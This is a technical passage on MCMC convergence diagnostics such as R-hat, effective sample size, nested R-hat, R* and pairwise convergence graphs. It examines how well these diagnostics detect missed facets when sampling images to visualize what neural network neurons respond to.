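W is the average variance within the chains. B is the variance between the chains' means, multiplied by N. The mean of N independent draws has a variance N times smaller than a single draw does, so the multiplication puts B on the same scale as W. A weighted average of the two gives a second estimate of the target's variance, and R-hat compares it with the first:

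V = ((N − 1)/N) W + (1/N) B

R-hat = √(V / W)

Early in a run, each chain has explored only part of the target, so W underestimates the true variance. V also includes the variation between the chains, and it tends to overestimate the true variance if their starting points were more spread out than the target. Both estimates approach the true variance as the chains get longer, so R-hat falls toward 1.

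In the running example, suppose two chains never leave A and two never leave B. The chain means are 0, 0, 6 and 6, so their variance is 4 × 3² / 3 = 12. W is 1, the coordinate's variance within either facet. For long chains, R-hat is about √(1 + 12) = √13, or 3.6. Now suppose all four chains stay in A. Their means are all close to 0 and R-hat is 1.00, the same as if the chains had explored both facets thoroughly.

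Chains can pass the R-hat and effective sample size (ESS) checks while missing a mode, even when the target distribution isn't unusual. In *MCMC Can See Can't See* (2026), four Langevin chains with an accept/reject rule pass the usual checks after 20,000 steps each, although all of them miss a mode with half the probability. A stricter threshold doesn't help. In *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic*, Vats and Knudson (2018) started all five chains in one of two equally probable modes, and R-hat fell below 1.0017 after 4,100 steps although no chain had found the other mode. *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that, for samplers that propose each new point independently of the current one, R-hat can fall below any fixed threshold above 1 with high probability while the estimate is still wrong.

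### Repairs to the formula

The original formula can also give 1.00 when the chains have clearly mixed poorly. Suppose two chains start in A and cross to B halfway through, while the other two do the reverse. Every chain then has mean 3 and variance 10, so R-hat is 1.00, although each chain has crossed only once. Split R-hat treats the two halves of each chain as separate chains. The eight half-chains have means of 0 or 6, and R-hat rises to 3.4. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) gives a similar example, in which R-hat is 1 and split R-hat is 1.56. An older test by John Geweke compares the average of an early stretch of a single chain with the average of a late one. *Stop the Sampler! Classifier-Based Adaptive Stopping for Sampling Kernels* (2026) lists it among the classical stopping rules.

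Even with splitting, R-hat can miss a chain whose variance differs from the others', and it can miss a chain centered elsewhere when the distribution has infinite variance. Vehtari and colleagues demonstrated both faults by simulation. For each case, they generated four chains of 1,000 draws, with a correlation of 0.3 between successive draws, and repeated this 1,000 times. In the first case, the draws had a normal distribution, but one chain had only a third of the variance of the others. In the second, the draws had a Cauchy distribution, whose heavy tails make its variance infinite, and one chain was two units to the right of the others. Split R-hat stayed well under 1.1 in every repetition of both cases.

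R-hat failed for a different reason in each case. A chain with too little variance can still have the right mean, and the between-chain variance B depends only on the chains' means. This might happen in feature visualization if one chain stayed close to the most typical image of a facet while the others explored unusual ones. In the Cauchy case, a few enormous draws inflated the within-chain variance W so much that the shift was negligible by comparison.

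Folding fixes the problem with unequal variances. It replaces each value with its distance from the median of all the draws, so a chain with too little spread now has a lower mean than the others. Rank normalization fixes the problem with heavy tails. It sorts all S = MN draws from all chains together and replaces the draw with rank r by

z ≈ Φ⁻¹(r / S)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A small correction keeps the highest rank from becoming infinite. The largest of 4,000 draws becomes about 3.6, however extreme it was. Vehtari and colleagues calculate split R-hat on the rank-normalized values, repeat the calculation on the folded values and report the larger result. This version detected both faulty chains.

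They also measured how large a fault has to be before long chains reveal it:

| Fault | Size detected at a threshold of 1.1 | Size detected at a threshold of 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| All chains share a trend | 30% of the total variance | 2% of the total variance |
| One chain has a different mean | 1 standard deviation | 1/3 of a standard deviation |
| One chain has too little spread | Under 1/4 of the others' standard deviation | Under 3/4 of the others' standard deviation |

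Rank normalization makes split R-hat less sensitive when the facets are far apart, because ranks discard the size of the gap between them. With two chains stuck in A and two in B, it lowers split R-hat from 3.4 to 1.7, which is still an obvious warning, but subtler failures can drop below the 1.01 threshold. Suppose that three long chains visit A and B in the correct 90:10 proportion and the fourth never leaves A. Split R-hat is about 1.011 on the raw coordinate and about 1.004 on the ranks, and folding doesn't raise it. The recommended version therefore passes, even though one chain in four has missed B entirely. The combined draws still include B, but in the wrong proportion, at 7.5% instead of 10%.

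The rank-normalized and folded R-hat can also miss other differences between chains. In *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2022) constructed chains whose distributions had different shapes but the same mean and the same average distance from the median, and this R-hat was still about 1. They propose calculating R-hat on whether each draw falls below a cutoff, then taking the largest value across all cutoffs. They acknowledge that their counterexamples may never occur in practice.

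### How much information the draws contain

Effective sample size corrects for the similarity between successive draws. Let ρₜ be the autocorrelation at lag t, which is the correlation between the monitored quantity at one step and its value t steps later. For a single chain of N draws,

ESS = N / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

If the draws are independent, every ρₜ is zero and ESS equals N. For the linear neuron described earlier, each Langevin step keeps a fraction 1 − ηλ of the image's displacement from the center. With ηλ = 0.1, the autocorrelations are 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, which add up to 9. ESS is therefore N/19, and 400 effective draws take 7,600 steps. This target has only one mode, so the autocorrelation comes entirely from small steps.

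Researchers have to estimate the autocorrelations from the draws. The estimates at long lags are mostly noise, so the software stops adding terms once the sum of two neighboring autocorrelations is no longer positive.

ESS also depends on what the researcher wants to estimate, so Vehtari and colleagues recommend reporting two values. Bulk ESS, calculated from rank-normalized draws, describes how well the chains have explored the center of the distribution. Tail ESS is the smaller of two ESS values, one for whether a draw falls below the 5% point of the distribution and one for whether it falls below the 95% point. In Vehtari and colleagues' test with 50 Cauchy-distributed coordinates and 4,000 draws, the worst coordinate had a tail ESS of only 34.

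Tail ESS is useful in the running example because B contains the highest 10% of values. The 95% point lies in the middle of B, so rare crossings between the facets would lower tail ESS. If B held only 1% of the probability, the 95% point would lie inside A, and tail ESS would mostly measure movement within A.

### When the chains are stuck in different modes

A chain that moves freely inside one facet can have almost no autocorrelation. If four stuck chains each produce 1,000 nearly independent draws, each has an ESS of about 1,000, and some software adds these to report a total of about 4,000. But the draws contain almost no information about the true proportions of A and B, because the proportions in the sample depend entirely on where the four chains started.

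Vehtari and colleagues instead combine the chains before estimating the autocorrelations:

ρₜ = 1 − (W − (1/M) Σ sₘ² ρₜ,ₘ) / V

Here ρₜ,ₘ is the autocorrelation at lag t within chain m. When the chains agree, V is close to W and the formula roughly averages the chains' autocorrelations. When the chains are stuck in different places and there is no autocorrelation within each chain, the formula becomes 1 − W/V, which is 1 − 1/R-hat². With two chains in A and two in B, this is 1 − 1/13 = 0.92 at every lag. The sum therefore grows with every lag, and ESS is about 4N / (2 × 0.92 × N) = 2.2.

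Vehtari and colleagues describe this result as close to the number of distinct modes found, and suggest using it to detect multiple modes. The count is only rough, though, and with the half-chains and rank normalization they recommend, the same example gives an ESS of about 6. A value this low is good evidence that the chains are stuck, but it doesn't show how many facets they have reached. If all four chains are stuck in A, the combined formula gives about 4,000, as does the simple sum.

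Problems with ESS when there are several modes also occur for samples that, like images, are not numbers to begin with. *On estimating the effective sample size of phylogenetic trees* (2026) found that ESS methods for evolutionary trees behaved well on one dataset and poorly on another, although both appeared to have two modes.

### Why the thresholds are 1.01 and 400

Vehtari and colleagues recommend at least four chains, an R-hat below 1.01 and a rank-normalized ESS above 400. They suggest four because multiple chains are more likely to reveal several modes or poor mixing, and most computers can run four in parallel without taking extra time.

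R-hat can dip below the older threshold of 1.1 long before the chains converge, because they may all first move toward the center of the distribution and then spread out again. Gelman and Rubin expected the disagreement between chains to shrink steadily, in which case running them longer after R-hat reached 1.1 would help little. Vehtari and colleagues found that premature dips below 1.01 were much rarer.

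Vats and Knudson make the weakness of 1.1 easier to see by relating R-hat to ESS:

R-hat ≈ √(1 + M / ESS)

An R-hat of 1.1 corresponds to about five effective draws per chain. With four chains split into eight halves, an R-hat of 1.01 corresponds to an effective sample size (ESS) of about 400, so the recommended thresholds for R-hat and ESS agree closely. Vehtari and colleagues chose 400 based on experience and simulations. They want an average of at least 50 effective draws per half-chain, because estimates of variance and autocorrelation are unreliable with fewer.

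Aiming for an ESS of 400 also reduces false alarms. Moins and colleagues calculated how often R-hat exceeds 1.01 by chance when four chains have converged and the monitored quantity is whether a draw falls below a fixed cutoff. This happens 57% of the time at an ESS of 100, 26% at 200 and 4% at 400. With more chains, the R-hat threshold that keeps false alarms at 5% rises to 1.03 for 15 chains and 1.14 for 100 chains.

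The R-hat threshold used to judge convergence varies widely between papers. Vats and Knudson sampled 100 papers from 2017 that cited Gelman and Rubin, and found that 43 used 1.1, 10 used a higher threshold and 12 used 1.01. *Bayesian Modeling for Aggregated Relational Data* (2025) noted that the 2024 documentation of Stan, a popular MCMC program, recommends 1.05. A published statement that "R-hat indicated convergence" is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold.

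R-hat and ESS can also depend on which draws the researcher keeps. Storing every image from a long chain takes a lot of memory, so a researcher might keep only every hundredth or so. Vehtari and colleagues ran four chains of 400,000 steps on a target with a narrow region that the sampler had trouble entering. They discarded the first half of each chain and kept every 200th draw of the rest. R-hat and ESS then showed no problem, although the estimated mean was more than three standard deviations from the value they got by rewriting the model in a form that is easier to sample. They suggest that this thinning removed the long stretches in which a chain stayed in one place, which would otherwise have raised the autocorrelation. For image chains, it would be sensible to record the monitored quantity at every step, which takes very little memory, and thin only the images.

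### What an ESS of 400 buys

Suppose the chains have mixed properly and the ESS for B's share is 400. The standard error of the estimated share is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) = 0.015, so the researcher would report that B accounts for 10% of the target, plus or minus 1.5 percentage points. That is accurate enough to support the claim that the neuron detects mostly A.

It is much weaker support for the claim that the neuron has no third facet. As with B earlier, n independent draws all miss a facet of share p with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) draws, or roughly 3/p.

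| Facet's share of the target | Chance that 400 independent draws miss it | Draws needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Less than 10⁻¹⁸ | 29 |
| 1% | 1.8% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 67% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 96% | 29,956 |

If a researcher examines 400 independent draws and finds no new facet, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, only facets that make up more than about 0.75% of the target distribution.

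Even this assumes perfect draws. ESS is the number of independent draws that would estimate one average as well as the chains do, and Vehtari and colleagues warn that the same chains may estimate other quantities much better or worse. An ESS of 3,000 for the mean coordinate therefore does not guarantee a 95% chance of having seen every 1-in-1,000 facet. If no chain has ever entered a facet, the estimated ESS can be high because the draws don't reflect how slowly the chains move into it.

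### Many short chains

A graphics processor (GPU) can pass a whole batch of images through a neural network at once, so running only four long chains leaves much of it idle. Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) note in *Nested R̂* that modern hardware can sometimes run thousands of chains almost as quickly as one. A researcher could then keep only the last image or last few images from each chain. *Sampling the Funnel* (2026), a survey of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, describes many short chains as the natural approach on such hardware. But every chain still needs its own burn-in, and if the burn-in is too short, averaging over more chains does not remove the bias they all share.

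Ordinary R-hat works badly for short chains, whose means differ simply because each one averages only a few draws. If each chain has five effective draws, R-hat stays at about √(1 + 1/5) = 1.10 or higher, however long the burn-in was. Margossian and colleagues ran 512 chains on a curved two-dimensional target. One draw from each chain was enough for the precision they wanted, but R-hat could still be above 1.01 after 1,000 draws per chain.

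Nested R-hat separates the effect of the starting point from this random variation. The researcher divides the chains into K groups, called superchains. All M chains in a superchain start from the same image but use different random noise. If the chains have forgotten where they started, the superchains' means differ only by chance, and the difference shrinks as M grows. If they haven't, the means stay apart. The formula is

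nested R-hat = √(1 + variance between superchain means / average variance within superchains)

With one draw per chain, fully converged chains give a value of √(1 + 1/M) on average, which is 1.004 when M = 128 and 1.06 when M = 8. The threshold therefore has to depend on M. Margossian and colleagues set it at √(1 + 1/M + τ), where τ is a small tolerance such as 0.0001.

They tested 2,048 chains, in 16 superchains of 128, on six targets. On five, once nested R-hat fell to the threshold, the errors were close to those expected from converged chains, though sometimes a little larger. The sixth had two well-separated modes of unequal size in 100 dimensions. Its chains had not converged after 1,000 steps, and nested R-hat correctly stayed large.

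*GPU-accelerated Bayesian inference for block-cave geometry recovery via muon tomography* (2026) reconstructs the shape of underground mine cavities using 32 superchains of 8 chains, and keeps only the last draw from each chain. The same design would suit feature visualization because it would yield 256 approximately independent images if the chains had converged.

But grouping the chains reduces the number of starting points. Suppose a facet's basin contains a tenth of the possible starting images. With 16 superchains, there is a 19% chance that none starts there, whether each superchain has 8 chains or 128. With 256 superchains, the chance is practically zero. Margossian and colleagues recommend between 8 and 256 superchains for 2,048 chains. A researcher looking for missing facets should probably choose a number near the top of that range.

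### Newer variants

*The MCMC convergence graph* (2026) calculates R-hat for each pair of chains and groups the chains that agree. Nazli and Sellentin (2026), in *NFDiag*, compare chains across all their coordinates at once instead of monitoring a single quantity, because chains can agree on every coordinate separately and still differ in how the coordinates vary together.

Nazli and Sellentin's method trains a flow model, the kind of network that Nijkamp and colleagues used for images, on the draws from one chain. It then measures the chains' overlap by checking whether the model assigns similar probabilities to the draws from another chain. To allow for the model's errors, they shuffle the two chains' draws together, divide them at random into two new sets and repeat the procedure. The score is the overlap for the real chains divided by the overlap for the shuffled ones. It is about 1 for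 converged chains and near 0 for chains with nothing in common, and they recommend a minimum of 0.9.

In 75 and 125 dimensions, some chains passed R-hat and ESS but scored well below 0.9. Part of the gap may come from a lenient test, since a chain passed if its average R-hat over all coordinates was below 1.01. An example from cosmology is more convincing. A chain of 100,000 draws in 250 dimensions had an R-hat below 1.01 and an ESS of at least 1,000 for every coordinate, but it scored only about 0.7. Running it ten times as long and keeping every tenth draw raised the score above 0.97.

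For feature visualization, the method could detect chains that combine visual properties differently, such as one that produces fur only with eyes and another that produces it only without them. But the embeddings used in earlier work have 4,096 coordinates, far more than the 250 that Nazli and Sellentin tested. For targets with several modes, they tested only independent draws. Those tests show that multiple modes don't cause false alarms, but they don't show how the score behaves when chains are stuck. Like R-hat, the score compares chains only with each other, so it would be about 1 if every chain explored A thoroughly but never reached B.

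## Which quantity should the diagnostics be computed on?

R-hat and ESS use one number per image, so they detect only the differences that this number reflects. The number could be a pixel's value, an entry of the latent code (the list of numbers that a generator turns into an image), the feature's activation, or a coordinate of an embedding from a separate network. It could also be a facet indicator, which equals 1 if the image belongs to a particular facet and 0 otherwise.

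The number should differ between facets but not vary with differences that don't matter. Suppose facets A and B of the running example are two kinds of animal. The table gives the R-hat to expect in two situations. In the middle column, two chains are stuck in A and two in B. In the right-hand column, all four chains visit both facets in the correct proportions, but two chains produce only animals facing left and two only animals facing right.

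| Monitored quantity | Chains stuck in different facets | Chains differ only in the direction the animals face |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Usually high | High |
| Entry of the latent code | Usually high | Usually high |
| Activation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Embedding coordinate that separates A from B | 3.6 | 1.00, if the coordinate ignores direction |
| Facet indicator | Infinite | 1.00 |

Only the embedding coordinate and the facet indicator give the right answer in both cases.

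### Activation

Activation is the easiest quantity to record, and LDAM already uses it to end the burn-in, but it is the weakest choice for judging coverage. In the running example, activation has the same distribution in both facets, so R-hat is 1.00 and ESS can be in the thousands no matter which facets the chains have visited.

Real neurons will often behave like this. Under the soft target, a facet with much lower activation than the others has almost no probability unless the prior strongly favors it, so the facets a sampler is likely to visit tend to have similar activations. CaffeNet's face neuron is one exception. Its dog faces appeared at much higher activations than its human faces, so chains stuck in those two ranges would produce a high R-hat. A low R-hat on activation is therefore very weak evidence that the chains have explored enough, although a high one is still a warning.

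Statisticians take a similar shortcut when they monitor only how well a model fits the data. *A Bayesian approach for clustering skewed data* (2020) ran three chains from different starting points and applied R-hat to the likelihood, with a threshold of 1.1. Chains that grouped the data differently but fitted it equally well would pass this test. *How trustworthy is your tree?* (2021) describes the same gap in evolutionary tree reconstruction, where a popular tool computes ESS for the log-likelihood and other continuous quantities but not for the shape of the tree.

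In a worked example from Stan's *Problematic Posteriors*, two constants in a model affect the fit only through their sum. R-hat was 5.2 for each constant, but 1.0 for both their sum and the log probability density. The disagreement is harmless there because only the sum matters. With images, the same pattern could mean that the chains are showing entirely different facets.

### Pixels and latent codes

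Monitoring pixels leads to the opposite error. Suppose a pixel has mean 0.2 when the dog faces left, mean 0.8 when it faces right, and standard deviation 0.1 either way. If two chains sample left-facing dogs and two sample right-facing dogs, the variance of the chain means is 4 × 0.3² / 3 = 0.12, and the variance within chains is 0.01. R-hat is then √(1 + 12) = 3.6, the same value the embedding coordinate gives when chains are stuck in different facets. Running the chains for longer may not help, because turning a dog around in small steps means passing through images that don't look like a dog.

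If an object can appear in ten positions and five colors, facing either way, one facet could contain 100 such modes. Pixel R-hat could then stay high long after the chains had found every facet.

The neuron and the question determine which differences are irrelevant. Nguyen and colleagues counted red, yellow and green peppers as separate facets, so color was relevant for them. For a neuron that detects curves, orientation may be the most important difference.

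Latent codes are shorter than images but have much the same problem. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán tried measuring the distance between images using both pixels and codes. Pixel distances were too sensitive to small changes. When they pushed the codes apart, some entries took extreme values and the images had large white spots. They got better images by passing each image through an encoder and measuring distance between the encoded versions. That experiment concerned optimization, but the same objection applies to diagnostics, because a large difference between two codes may not be one that anyone cares about.

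### Label switching

Statisticians have dealt with irrelevant modes for decades in mixture models, which describe data as coming from several groups. Suppose a model divides people's heights into two groups with means of 160 and 175 centimeters. Calling the shorter group "1" and the taller "2" fits exactly as well as the reverse, so the target distribution has two identical modes. With K groups there are K! identical modes, or 720 for six groups. Statisticians call a chain's movement between these modes label switching.

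According to the guide to Stan, label switching compromises both R-hat and ESS because they depend on the mean of a parameter such as "the mean of group 1", which changes when the labels do. Celeux, Kamary and colleagues (2018), in *Computational Solutions for Bayesian Inference in Mixture Models*, argue that failing to visit all the modes is not a primary concern as long as the chain properly explores the mixture distributions, which are the same under any labelling. For feature visualization, the equivalent would be exploring every facet, but not necessarily every mirror image.

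Three remedies for label switching have counterparts for images:

- *Monitor something the labels don't affect.* *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) checked the overall mean of the mixture instead of any one group's mean. With images, one could average an embedding coordinate over each image and its mirror image.
- *Relabel the draws afterwards.* In *Diagnosing convergence under label-switching*, a thread on Stan's forum, a user with a six-group model sorted the groups by size in every draw, and R-hat and ESS improved dramatically. One could likewise flip every image so that the animal faces left. Another participant objected that sorting changes the distribution of the draws, and that R-hat and ESS assume an unaltered Markov chain.
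- *Make the chain switch.* Celeux and colleagues describe a sampler that shuffles the labels at random after every draw. An image sampler could propose a mirror flip from time to time and use the accept/reject rule to decide whether to keep it.

None of these makes a chain more likely to find a new facet, and the first can hide many real differences. The overall mean of a mixture doesn't depend on the labels, but groups at 160 and 175 can have the same overall mean as groups at 150 and 185. Activation has the same defect. It may not depend on which way a dog faces, but in the running example it also doesn't depend on whether the image is from A or B.

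Irrelevant modes can still help assess convergence. *Bayesian Finite Mixture Models* (2024) points out that statisticians can use identical modes this way because they know the modes exist. If the prior and the neuron treat mirror images alike, every left-facing mode has a right-facing counterpart with the same probability. If chains run without flip proposals never turn an animal around, they are failing to cross at least some barriers between modes, and there may be others between facets.

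### Weights and predictions

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, compared R-hat on two kinds of quantity from the same chains. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. They sampled the weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, running three chains for each of two networks. One classified small CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, and the other classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative.

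They first calculated R-hat on the networks' predicted probabilities for test examples. It was below 1.1 for about 91% of the CIFAR-10 probabilities and 98% of the IMDB ones. They then calculated it on the weights. Most values were small, but some were so large that the chains were clearly sampling different distributions of weights.

Weights can disagree while predictions agree, partly because swapping two hidden neurons, along with their connections, leaves every prediction unchanged. *Improved Analysis for Hessian-free High-resolution Monte Carlo Sampling* (2026) compares predicted probabilities for this reason. Its test network has only 13 parameters and three hidden neurons, which can be ordered in 6 ways. Because the network uses the tanh function, reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a hidden neuron, including its bias, also leaves the predictions unchanged. Together,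 these symmetries give 6 × 2³ = 48 equivalent settings of the weights.

Izmailov and colleagues think a single chain is extremely unlikely to jump between isolated modes, so they infer that each chain explores a connected region that already contains networks with diverse predictions. An image chain might similarly show every facet without visiting every mode. However, 1.1 is a lenient threshold, and 9% of the CIFAR-10 probabilities exceeded even that. The predictions covered only the test examples, so networks that agree on those could still differ on other inputs.

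Izmailov and colleagues monitored each sampled network's predictions for a whole test set, which together capture much of how the network behaves. An image's whole embedding is a closer counterpart to those predictions than its activation, which is a single number. So the fact that activation is also a network output doesn't make it the right quantity to monitor.

### Using an embedding

An embedding often has thousands of coordinates, and the researcher won't know in advance which of them separate the facets. Taking the largest R-hat across all coordinates risks false alarms. At the 4% rate that Moins and colleagues calculated for an ESS of 400, about 160 of 4,096 coordinates would have an R-hat above 1.01 by chance.

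The diagnostics can also be computed on the distances between images. *Quantifying MCMC Exploration of Phylogenetic Tree Space* (2014) did this for evolutionary trees, comparing the mean squared distance between trees from the same chain with that between trees from different chains. In the running example, the mean squared distance on the embedding coordinate is 2 between images from the same facet and 38 between images from different facets. With two chains stuck in each facet, the mean is 2 within a chain and 26 across pairs of different chains. The square root of 26/2 is 3.6, the same as R-hat.

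Distances over the whole embedding can dilute the signal, though. If the embedding has 4,096 independent coordinates with variance 1 and only one separates the facets, the two averages become 8,216 and 8,192. The square root of their ratio is 1.0015, which would pass any usual threshold.

The result can also depend on the choice of distance. *On the importance of assessing topological convergence in Bayesian phylogenetic inference* (Brusselmans, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) re-examines 1,000 trees, sampled in three independent runs, that relate 1,610 Ebola genomes. The paper plots each tree's distance from the first tree. The three runs separate clearly under a distance that counts the groupings of genomes found in one tree but not the other, but they are indistinguishable under a distance that compares how many branching points lie between each pair of genomes. The ESS also depended on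 which single number was used to summarize each tree. It was satisfactory for the height of the root but only 20 for the total length of the branches.

The result also depended on the reference point. For 1,000 trees from two runs on HIV data, distances from the first tree did not separate the runs, but distances between all pairs of trees did, and so did distances from either run's summary tree. For images, it would be sensible to measure distances from several references, including typical images from each chain.

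Using a facet indicator avoids having to choose a coordinate, and the indicator's ESS directly gives the standard error of the facet's share. *MCMC Can See Can't See* supports this choice by proving, for a broad class of samplers, that the best quantities to monitor late in a run are close to those whose averages take longest to stop depending on the starting point. If a chain moves freely inside A and B but rarely crosses between them, the slowest such quantity is approximately the indicator of B.

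The quantity can be approximate. In the paper's geometry, choosing directions up to 30 degrees away from the ideal ones raises the bound on the undetected error by at most 15.5%. A researcher can estimate the slow quantities from pilot runs, but if those runs all stay in A, the researcher won't find the one that separates A from B. Defining an indicator also requires knowing that B exists.

Checking known categories one at a time can also hide a broader disagreement between runs. Brusselmans and colleagues treated each of the 6,859 groupings in the Ebola trees as a separate indicator, and 94% had an ESS above 200. The three runs still produced systematically different trees.

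### Training a classifier to tell chains apart

Lambert and Vehtari (2020), in *R**, proposed a diagnostic that uses all the coordinates at once. If the chains have mixed, nobody should be able to tell which chain a draw came from. The calculation has four steps:

1. Split each chain into halves, as for split R-hat.
2. Put a random 70% of the draws in a training set and the rest in a test set.
3. Train a classifier to predict which chain each draw came from. They recommend two types, gradient-boosted trees and random forests, both of which combine many decision trees.
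4. Multiply the classifier's accuracy on the test set by the number of chains.

The result, R*, is about 1 if the classifier does no better than guessing. With two chains stuck in A and two in B, a good classifier recognizes the facet but has to guess between the two chains in it. Without splitting, it is right half the time, so R* is 4 × 0.5 = 2.

R*'s main advantage is that it can detect differences in how coordinates vary together. Lambert and Vehtari generated four chains of 2,000 independent draws with two coordinates each. Every coordinate had the same distribution in every chain, but in one chain the two coordinates had a correlation of 0.9. R-hat was below 1.001 and ESS was above 7,000, so the usual checks passed. R* averaged 1.14 with boosted trees and 1.27 with random forests. In a 250-dimensional example, R-hat was below 1.01 for every coordinate while R* averaged 1.06, although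 low ESS values also revealed that problem.

R* can also help when one of four chains never leaves A and the others visit A and B correctly. Rank-normalized R-hat is about 1.004 in this case, which is low enough to pass. The best possible classifier would identify which chain a draw came from 27.5% of the time, giving an R* of 1.10. But with 1,000 draws per chain, the test set has only 1,200 draws, and R* varies by about 0.05 by chance. Detecting this failure reliably would take several thousand draws per chain.

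R* has other drawbacks. Its value changes with each calculation because the split of the draws and the classifier's training are both random. Lambert and Vehtari suggest using the classifier's predicted probabilities to generate a range of values. R* also tends to fall as the number of chains rises, and they don't give a threshold that adjusts for this. The calculation takes seconds for small models, but took considerably longer than R-hat for models with thousands of parameters. They applied it to a model with 4,719 parameters, so an embedding of 4,096 coordinates should be manageable.

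Successive images in a chain are similar, so a random split often puts one image in the training set and its near-copy in the test set. The classifier could then identify a chain from an incidental background, even if all the chains visit the same facets. In Lambert and Vehtari's tests, this effect shrank as the chains got longer. Thinning the chains, which means keeping fewer draws, also reduces it, but they warn that this can remove the evidence that a chain got stuck.

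The classifier does not distinguish relevant differences from irrelevant ones, either. If trained on pixels, it could separate the chains by which way the animals face. It makes more sense to train it on an embedding, then use its ranking of the most informative coordinates to choose which images to inspect. Nazli and Sellentin's score, which replaces the classifier with a flow model, should also be computed on an embedding.

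### What if the embedding misses the difference?

All of these methods fail if the embedding puts two facets in nearly the same place. Suppose the facets' means differ by d standard deviations on a coordinate, and two chains are stuck in each facet. R-hat for long chains is then √(1 + d²/3), which is below 1.01 whenever d is less than about 0.25. If that holds for every coordinate, the R-hat check passes even though no chain has crossed between the facets. A facet indicator that relies on clusters in the embedding would fail for the same reason.

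The risk is probably greatest when the embedding comes from the network under study. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán took theirs from a late layer of CaffeNet and used it to visualize CaffeNet's own neurons. A network may represent two kinds of image similarly because it has not learned to distinguish them. AlexNet's face neuron, for example, responded to houses whose windows resembled eye sockets. If a later layer also represented those houses much like faces, an embedding from that layer could hide the response a researcher would most want to find.

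Facets are kinds of input that people consider distinct, so the claim "this neuron detects only faces" is false if the neuron also detects houses, whether or not the network distinguishes the two. The network's own embedding is a reasonable standard if the question is instead which inputs the network treats differently, because a difference it ignores has no effect on its behavior.

It is therefore better to take the embedding from a separately trained network, preferably one with different training data and a different task. Two networks trained on the same photographs may well confuse the same things. CLIP, which learned to match images with text, might separate houses from faces even where an image classifier does not. A researcher can test an embedding beforehand by checking that it separates photographs of things the neuron might respond to, such as human faces, dog faces and masks.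 This test covers only the categories someone has thought of, so it might leave out houses.

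## When chains disagree, are they showing separate facets or poor mixing?

A high R-hat shows that chains disagree, but not why. With two chains stuck in facet A and two in facet B, R-hat on the embedding coordinate is 3.6. Four chains moving slowly through one broad facet can produce the same value, for example if their means are 0, 2.7, 5.4 and 8.1 and each has a variance of 1. Running the slow chains for longer would probably bring them together. The stuck chains might need millions of steps to cross between facets, but they have already found two facets. Their disagreement is a useful result if the researcher only wants to know which facets exist, but a failure if the researcher wants the proportions.

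### Grouping the chains

*The MCMC convergence graph*, which Gu, Lakatos and Hamis published in September 2026, replaces the single R-hat with one for each pair of chains:

1. Calculate R-hat for every pair. Eight chains make 28 pairs.
2. Draw a dot for each chain, and a line between two dots if the pair's R-hat is below a threshold, by default 1.05.
3. Put chains in the same group if lines connect them, either directly or through other chains.
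4. Count K, the number of groups with at least two chains, and I, the number of isolated chains.

For long chains with equal variance, an R-hat threshold of 1.05 flags pairs whose means differ by more than about 0.55 standard deviations. Gu and colleagues prefer this threshold to 1.01 because R-hat is noisier when computed from only two chains.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| K = 1, I = 0 | All chains agree. They have explored the whole target, or they are all in the same mode. |
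| K ≥ 2, I = 0 | The chains have settled in K different modes, with at least two chains in each. |
| I ≥ 1 | At least one chain agrees with no other. It has found a mode by itself, or it has mixed badly. |

Pairwise R-hats distinguish the two examples above. The stuck chains form two groups of two, while the creeping chains have pairwise R-hats of about 1.9 or more, so all four are isolated. Calculating split R-hat on an isolated chain alone can help show why it is isolated. The value should be near 1 if the chain has settled in a mode of its own, and high if the chain is still creeping.

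The method assumes that each chain stays in one mode, and it can misgroup a chain that moves between modes. Suppose a chain divides its time equally between A and B. Its R-hat is 1.24 with any chain that stayed in one facet, so the method classifies it as isolated, although it has explored more than the others. A chain that visits A and B in the correct 90:10 proportion has an R-hat of only 1.02 with chains that never left A, so the method groups it with them. An isolated chain's images are therefore worth looking at before the chain is discarded.

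Confirming M modes takes at least 2M chains, and usually more, because random starting points don't spread evenly. If each of n chains is equally likely to end up in any of the M modes, the expected number of isolated chains is

n(1 − 1/M)ⁿ⁻¹

With eight chains and three modes this is 0.47, and with 16 chains it is 0.04. But the basins of a neuron's facets are unlikely to be equal in size. If B's basin contains a tenth of the starting points, there is a 43% chance that none of eight chains starts there, a 38% chance that exactly one does, and only a 19% chance that two or more do. It takes 46 chains to have a 95% chance of at least two starting there.

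Adding chains also raises the chance that at least one will fail to agree with the others for reasons unrelated to modes. If each chain has a 5% risk of this, 50 chains have a 92% chance of producing at least one isolated chain. Gu and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with different numbers of chains and looking for a range in which K stops changing.

They tested the graph with eight chains of 1,000 draws each, after 1,000 steps of burn-in:

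| Target | Ordinary R-hat | Sizes of the groups |
|---|---|---|
| A single region, in three shapes | At most 1.005 | 8 |
| Two equally probable Gaussian modes | 5.7 | 5 and 3 |
| One line fitted to data from two lines, in three versions | 26 to 45 | 4 and 4; 5 and 3; 6 and 2 |
| Model of a drug's movement through the body | 8 to 18 | 5 and 3 |

The graph showed the right number of modes each time. Of the two equally probable modes, one received five chains and the other three, so, as Gu and colleagues warn, a group's share of the chains is not its share of the probability. The drug model's two groups came from label switching, since exchanging two of its compartments leaves every prediction unchanged. Mirror images could split an image sampler's chains in the same way, so someone still has to look at the images to decide whether two groups are two facets.

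In a further test with three equal modes, K settled at 3 for all ten random seeds only with 23 or more chains. When Gu and colleagues made the modes slightly wider, isolated chains remained in a run of 24 until the threshold was raised above 1.11. All these targets had at most eight dimensions, and none of those in the table made the chains mix badly within a single region. The tests are therefore good evidence that the graph can count well-separated modes, but weak evidence that it can recognize poor mixing.

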